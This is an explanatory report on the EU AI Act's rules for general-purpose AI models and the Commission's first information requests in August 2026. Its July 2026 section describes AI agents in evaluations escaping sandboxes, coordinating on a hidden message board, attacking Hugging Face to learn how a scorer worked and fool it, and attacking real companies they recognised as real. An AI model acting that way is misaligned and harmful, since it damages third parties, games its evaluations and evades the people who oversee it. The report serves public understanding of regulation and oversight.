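# The European Union's first formal information requests to general-purpose AI providers, August 2026

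## What the AI Act requires of companies that make general-purpose AI models

In the week of 24 August 2026 the European Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. It asked how they handle the safety and security of their most advanced models, and how they comply with copyright and training-data rules. This was the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers over these companies under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It had held those powers only since 2 August.

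*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer for providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first use of the powers on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published the same day, places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission discussed the requests at its press briefing on 1 September but did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one was not an accusation.

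The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national authorities supervise most other AI products. Under Article 3 of the Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office's requests and decisions are legally the Commission's own.

Most of the Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. Chapter V governs general-purpose models themselves, however they are later used, and the August requests concerned duties under that chapter.

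The EU amended the Act shortly before the requests went out, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote only one paragraph of Chapter V, the one on codes of practice, and did not change the definitions, thresholds, duties or dates for models.

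### Which models and which companies

The current text of the AI Act, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model becomes what the Act calls an AI system only once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

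That definition contains no number, and developers could dispute what counts as significant generality. The European Commission therefore gives a rule of thumb in its online answers to companies' questions. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that much computation. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it may fall outside the law if it lacks generality, and a model below it may still be covered. The threshold comes from the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, not from the Act itself. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says in them that they will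 guide its enforcement.

A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, and the AI Office can write to that representative instead of the provider.

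Chapter V places duties only on providers, so an employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff has none under the chapter. A company that develops a model and keeps it in-house may still have duties. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU, or if its use affects the rights of people there.

Thousands of companies adapt models that others developed. The Commission regards such a company as a new provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, so modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would have to take more than 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near this threshold, so for now the duties stay with a fairly small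 group of original developers.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act puts heavier duties on companies that make the most advanced models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard changes as those models improve.

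Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. Unlike the lower figure, the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, and the July amendments did not change it. The Commission can change it by secondary legislation when the technology makes it outdated.

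A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate before a large training run begins whether it will cross the threshold. A provider may contest the classification with evidence that its model is less capable than the leading ones. Evidence of good safeguards generally does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level. The extra duties apply while the provider contests the classification.

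Training computation is only a rough measure of a model's capability, partly because of how the rules count it. Developers often train a model on text written by a larger model. If that text is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the computation used to generate it, but not the computation used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore gain considerable ability from a larger one and stay under the 10^25 threshold. The Act covers such cases by letting the Commission designate a model as presenting systemic risk regardless of how much computation its training used. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

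### What every provider must do

Article 53 lists four duties:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider keeps an up-to-date record of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and gives it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The record includes the model's energy consumption, or an estimate of it.
- **Information for companies that build on the model.** These companies need to know enough about its capabilities and limits to meet their own duties under the Act.
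- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must find and respect the reservations by which copyright holders withhold their works from text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which model training relies.
- **A training-data summary.** The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" account of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

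Only the training-data summary has to be public. The technical documentation stays with the company until an authority asks for it, so much of the law's practical effect depends on authorities making those requests. Providers must also cooperate with the Commission, which has to keep trade secrets confidential.

### What providers of the most advanced models must add

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

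- **Evaluation.** It must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
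- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that the model runs on from intrusion, theft and leaks.

When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave examples of these risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, models that escape human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights.

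The scope of the duty to report incidents is not fully settled. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems, and a break-in at a software company might well not meet it. The Commission interprets the duty more broadly for models, so that providers must also report serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. The article itself does not contain this wording.

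Another difficulty is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, while Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from development. How the two provisions fit together became an active question in the autumn of 2026.

### Open-source models

Developers who give their models away are exempt from some of these requirements. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if they are outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative.

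The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, so putting the weights online under a restrictive licence is not enough. In the Commission's reading, the developer also may not monetise the model. The developer must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use.

Even then, the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission reasons that publishing a model reveals a lot about the model but almost nothing about the data used to train it. The parameters, which anyone can download, don't show which books or websites were used in training, or whether the developer respected copyright owners' reservations of rights.

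The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Their developers have every duty in Articles 53 to 55, as they would if the models were closed. Copyright and training data are therefore the subjects the AI Office can raise with every provider the rules already cover, while questions under Article 55 concern only the much smaller group whose models carry systemic risk.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

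Phrases in the AI Act such as "state of the art" and "sufficiently detailed" give companies little practical guidance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, turns them into concrete steps. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

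A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. In return, it takes on specific commitments, such as the safety chapter's requirement to send the AI Office a framework for managing systemic risk and a report on the model. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must work out its own way of meeting them, describe it to the AI Office, and argue that it is adequate.

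The preamble to the July 2026 amendments states that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office need not assume that a company complies with the Act because it has signed the Code. It can question signatories just as it can any other provider. Under the Act, the presumption comes from following European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that are eventually meant to replace the Code.

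The same amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and it has judged this one adequate. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code through a drafting oversight, but the preamble makes it clear enough that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

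### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the rules for models arrived in stages.

| Date | What changes for providers |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

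So for a year, providers had legal duties that nobody could force them to meet. The July amendments kept the August 2026 date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in a note to clients. The firm also advised providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document how they decided.

The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, as one model. A company might release a product under a new name in late 2026, after months of additional training, and still have until August 2027 to comply if the same run produced a model that was on sale before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this is the case. The Commission acknowledges that the answer may depend on technical details of training that the company has not published.

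## August 2025 to June 2026: a year of informal supervision

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office could only "engage informally with providers", as Christoph put it in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

The European Commission considered some duties straightforward, such as telling the Office that a company is training a model with systemic risk, and wanted those notifications without further delay. It accepted that some providers would need longer to meet the more complex duties. If a company had not yet carried out everything in the Code of Practice, the Commission would assume good faith and help it catch up. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code gives the cybersecurity measures as an example of commitments that may take a signatory some time.

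### Technical compliance dialogues

The Office did most of this work through what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges with a provider about how it meets its duties. The Commission says they covered how companies assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models, and were meant to improve those practices. It also encouraged companies to talk to the Office while a model was still in training, so that they could sort out compliance early and still release the model on time.

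Alongside these talks, providers of the most advanced models had to send the Office notifications and incident reports, and signatories of the Code also had to send their risk-management frameworks and model reports. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also keep detailed records of this work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

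Signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about how people use models and how the models behave could supplement pre-release tests. The agenda also covered web crawling and copyright reservations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

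The Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" because they let it both assess compliance and clear up providers' questions. That is a reasonable way to start with a law this vague, because a company that is unsure what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation can ask before it runs one. The Commission said the dialogues would continue after August 2026 and, if anything, intensify, with formal powers available where the dialogues are not enough.

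Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this worked, because the Commission describes the dialogues without saying how many there were, naming any company or reporting any specific resulting change.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission announced the first group of signatories on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported that the group had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The Commission's later list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission does not explain there why the list is shorter.

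Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the copyright and transparency rules. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach".

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

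TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories. Their absence became more important as Chinese models improved. Press reports have compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 model with the larger American ones. Moonshot is not on the Commission's current list either.

Not signing the Code has disadvantages, at least on paper. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that it would trust them more because they are open about their measures. It suggested that other companies write a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. Those companies could also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office would know less about them. But the Office could not enforce such requests before August 2026.

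### The dispute over Mythos

The most public test of the informal approach began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of mainly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, describes the worry in Europe that banks, software companies and governments there could not test their defences in the same way.

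Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* that the Commission had contacted Anthropic and soon received "certain information". Anthropic was not yet offering its cybersecurity models in the EU, so it was awkward to rely on a law about models on the EU market, and Regnier pointed to the Code instead. He argued in Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) that Anthropic, as a signatory, had to assess and reduce risks even from a service it might never offer in Europe.

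By 4 May Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis in Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026), but the Commission still did not have the model.

Two days later, a European Parliament committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic had declined its invitation, reportedly because it came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the committee that the talks had not produced access.

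By contrast, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its programme for governments. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May. Nobody had yet decided who in the EU institutions would receive access, although some headlines said OpenAI was granting it. Regnier named the AI Office, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital department as candidates, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

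Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic. Accounts differ on how hard it had pushed for access. Landauro reported for Reuters that Regnier said the two sides had not discussed access at all, while Schaefer understood from the same day's briefing that the Commission had been trying to get it for weeks. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question.

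Anthropic may not have been free to give the EU access to Mythos. White House officials had rejected its plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations, citing security. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that EU access would probably need American approval too. European finance ministers wanted the model for their banks, and at the end of May Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to press their case with the company.

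Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson said in The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Those conditions included how ENISA would keep its access secure.

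### What August would change

Throughout the spring, EU officials reminded Anthropic that enforcement would begin in August. Regnier said in May that the Commission would then make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". When Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model, Pisonero Hernández noted in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the Commission would be able to demand access to models from 2 August.

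After 2 August, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, and a provider that refuses can be fined. The Next Web wrote that the Act had no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model with European regulators, which is wrong for the period after that date.

Still, the threat was weaker than it sounded. Article 92 provides for evaluating a model to check whether its provider complies with the law or whether the model poses systemic risks. ENISA was to use Mythos to defend computer systems, and a power to evaluate models probably could not have secured that use. It was also unclear whether the power applied to a model that Anthropic kept off the EU market.

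In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes how the shutdown made the danger of relying on American technology harder to ignore for governments already uneasy about it. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The next day the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

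Anthropic appeared before the Parliament committee on 14 July, but it sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of the policy chief the committee had asked for. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe". Sioli told the same hearing that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a blueprint for organising access to such models, including the choice of trusted users.

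### Cooperation or dependence

The Commission regards the year as one of successful cooperation. It credited Anthropic's offer to ENISA to "strong bilateral cooperation and engagement", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. By late May, it said it had received "extensive information" about the risks of Mythos.

The Office seems to have learned something useful from all this. At the hearing on 6 May, Sioli said that the Office's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. She tied the jump in hacking skill to broader improvements in the model and concluded that other companies' models would soon have similar skills. The Office reached these findings without access to the model. OpenAI made its offer within days of the hearing.

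Critics say the regulator depended on companies' goodwill, and the dispute over access is strong evidence for their view. The Decoder argued that EU regulators could examine the most advanced models only if the companies volunteered access. Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos itself, while the AI Office had to work from information it could not check against the model. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted experienced testers and a low risk of leaks. He said the British institute had a track record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

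Goodwill also depends on what a company stands to gain. LaCasse describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU's access to the leading systems was uncertain. OpenAI made its offer just as its rival was under pressure. Such an offer is still useful to a regulator, but the regulator can't count on getting one from every company or when it needs one.

Outside cybersecurity, some plain legal duties were still unmet at the end of the informal year. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it still could not find 20 of the training-data summaries it was looking for.

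The Commission's case on information is plausible, although it rests largely on the Commission's own statements. The critics are right about access in the spring of 2026, but part of the obstacle was in Washington, where the AI Act has no force.

Events after August support this. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer, and Regnier attributed the access to "constructive collaboration" with the company. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newer version, 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and ENISA had it within about a week.

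Christoph had warned in May that relying on informal engagement for too long would damage the Office's credibility. One option he described was to send every signatory of the Code a formal information request asking how it was keeping its commitments. This would make such requests a routine part of supervision and expose gaps in compliance before companies came to treat them as accepted practice.

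## July 2026: AI agents break into outside organisations

Lucilla Sioli had told the European Parliament in May that other companies' models would soon match Mythos at hacking. Between 21 July and 5 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers. Every case arose in an evaluation rather than in a customer's use of the model (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

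The evaluations measured how well a model can attack computer systems. Companies run such tests against practice targets inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to have no open route to the internet. They also leave out some of the safeguards in customers' versions, such as filters that block hacking, to see the model's full ability. If the isolation fails, few other protections keep the model from attacking real systems.

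### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model had carried it out.

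Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking problems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The other was a more capable research model, which the company said on 28 July it had never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The split matters in Europe because the AI Act's duties attach to models on the market.

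The trouble had started during training in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents (copies of a model that each work on a task with software tools) were supposed to run separately, but they began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store and later found a way through it to the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The people who dealt with an outage of the same store in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed the faults they knew about, which happened to wipe the messages, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

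Most of the intrusion into Hugging Face took place on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI's investigators connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day. By then agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company says this did not affect customer data or products.

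OpenAI found that, besides affecting Hugging Face, its agents had used four accounts on four other services, with login details that were exposed on the internet. It also describes an agent taking over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

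### METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the most detailed independent account. By its count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

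Many of these agents were working on impossible tasks that ExploitGym's developers had included by accident. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. They then spent much of their effort trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and METR thinks this was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

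Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused over this, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part.

METR's findings differ from OpenAI's first account, in which the models went to Hugging Face to get the test solutions. That account also left out the message board, which OpenAI researchers described publicly on 5 August. So at the end of July, when European officials first commented, the public did not know that hundreds of agents had acted together.

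OpenAI defined the investigation's narrow scope and could redact non-public information. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

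METR's counts are still the best public figures for the attack. But the agreed scope of its work did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned fixes. A regulator enforcing Article 55 would need answers on these matters from OpenAI itself.

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own past test runs on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins, which it made public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

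The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. Anthropic's models therefore did not need to exploit a previously unknown software flaw to get out, as OpenAI's had.

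Each break-in involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real. It carried on in all four runs of the test.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry that programmers use. In the hour or so before the registry removed it, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
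- An internal research model, which Anthropic does not plan to release, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them when it published, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April. All three models were undergoing pre-release tests when the incidents happened, and Anthropic had released two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, by the time of the disclosure.

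In July Anthropic described the episode as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend), but it later changed its mind. In a fuller assessment after the summer, it reported re-running Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and regrets making strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

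The research model looks worse after the reassessment too. It kept attacking in most re-runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, which its July search had missed.

### Meta's Muse Spark 1.1

On 5 August The Information reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test and changed that company's internal systems. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta confirmed the breach the same day but did not name the model. SiliconANGLE also reports that Muse Spark 1.1 was released in July. Nobody has publicly named the affected company.

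Irregular had run this test as well. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes the firm as saying that the cause was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as in Anthropic's case, and reports its statement that the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

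Meta gave far less detail than the other two companies. It did not say when the breach happened, so it is unclear whether the model was already on sale. Two days after the disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask for a dated timeline, including when Meta detected the activity and when it warned the affected organisation (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency.

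### What the Commission knew by 31 July

On Friday 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of the first two cases before making them public, and would send more information. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Another said the incidents showed why developers need to monitor their models properly.

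The remark carried some weight because it came on a Friday, two days before the Commission gained the power to compel answers. The Commission announced the start of enforcement the same day, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described the announcement in the context of the two companies' disclosures. Meta's case became public five days later, so the officials' account of early warnings does not cover it.

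### The duty to report serious incidents

Telling the Commission was a legal requirement, because Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not set a number of days.

The Code of Practice sets incident-reporting deadlines for companies that signed its safety chapter. The time allowed depends on the harm and normally runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

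| Kind of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The initial report covers when the incident began and ended, what harm it caused and to whom, the chain of events, which model was involved and what evidence there is of its role. It also covers what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then it should have analysed the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and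 any related patterns or near misses found in its monitoring.

Reporting in stages suits cases like these, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's first explanations needed correcting within weeks.

Under the Commission's broad reading of "serious incident", the break-ins appear to be cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. That assumes the duty covers models still being tested, which came into dispute in October. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and informed the Commission before going public on 21 July, well within the deadline. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July, so its initial report would have been due by 29 July, a day before it published. The officials did not say which day Anthropic contacted them, or whether either company's private briefing contained everything the Code requires. Meta never signed the Code, so if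 the reporting duty applied to its model, the only deadline was "without undue delay".

A bigger weakness is that the deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic reacted within days once it looked, but by then the oldest of its three July cases was about three months old, and the January case went undetected until August. A company that monitors its tests poorly can meet every reporting deadline and still leave the AI Office uninformed for months. The Office has to ask how a company monitors its tests to find out whether this is happening.

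### How far the incidents explain the August requests

Fairly little documented evidence links the incidents to the requests. Officials raised the possibility of formal follow-up on 31 July, and the requests, which included questions about safety, went out about four weeks later. Press reports connected the requests to the incidents, and Virkkunen also referred to the summer's incidents.

The break-ins probably only partly explain the requests, and even that link is an inference. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, but only three had disclosed break-ins. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was expected to start with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. Christoph had also suggested formal requests in May, before any of the break-ins became public.

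The Commission would probably have sent some requests in its first months of enforcement anyway, but the incidents probably made the safety questions more urgent. The incidents do not explain the questions about copyright and training data, which arose from separate duties that had applied to providers since August 2025.

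## August 2026: the power to demand information and how it is used

The letters of 24 August relied on Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. The July amendments left the article unchanged. Most other steps the AI Office can take, such as testing a company's model or fining the company, are likely to start with a request of this kind.

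### What the Commission may ask for

Under the current text of *Article 91*, the European Commission may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, including the record of how the provider trained and tested its model. It may also demand "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

Unless an exemption applies, a company should already have the documentation, so one that cannot produce it has effectively admitted a breach. The additional information is much more open-ended. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Commission has a similar power in EU competition cases, where a request can involve collecting hundreds of thousands of documents. The Commission wants drafts as well as final versions because it believes drafts can reveal what a company intended.

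The main limit is that the Commission may request only information it needs to assess compliance. In competition cases, companies may withhold their correspondence with outside lawyers who are qualified in the European Economic Area. Article 91 doesn't mention this privilege, but the privilege is part of EU law's protection of fundamental rights, so it probably applies to these requests too.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. The dialogue is optional, so a provider can't object if the Office skips it. The Act does not explain how a structured dialogue differs from the technical compliance dialogues of the previous year. The Commission may also send a request if its Scientific Panel asks for one.

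Each request has to contain:

- its legal basis and purpose
- a description of the information the Commission wants
- a deadline
- a warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 91 sets no minimum deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which contains the detailed rules for enforcement against model providers, requires the European Commission to weigh all the interests concerned whenever it sets a time limit under the Act. A company that needs longer must apply before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm its investigation.

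The provider or its authorised representative must supply the answer. If the provider is a company, the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it answer on its behalf. Its lawyers may also submit the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for any mistakes and can still be fined if an outside law firm made them.

### Must a company answer a "simple request"?

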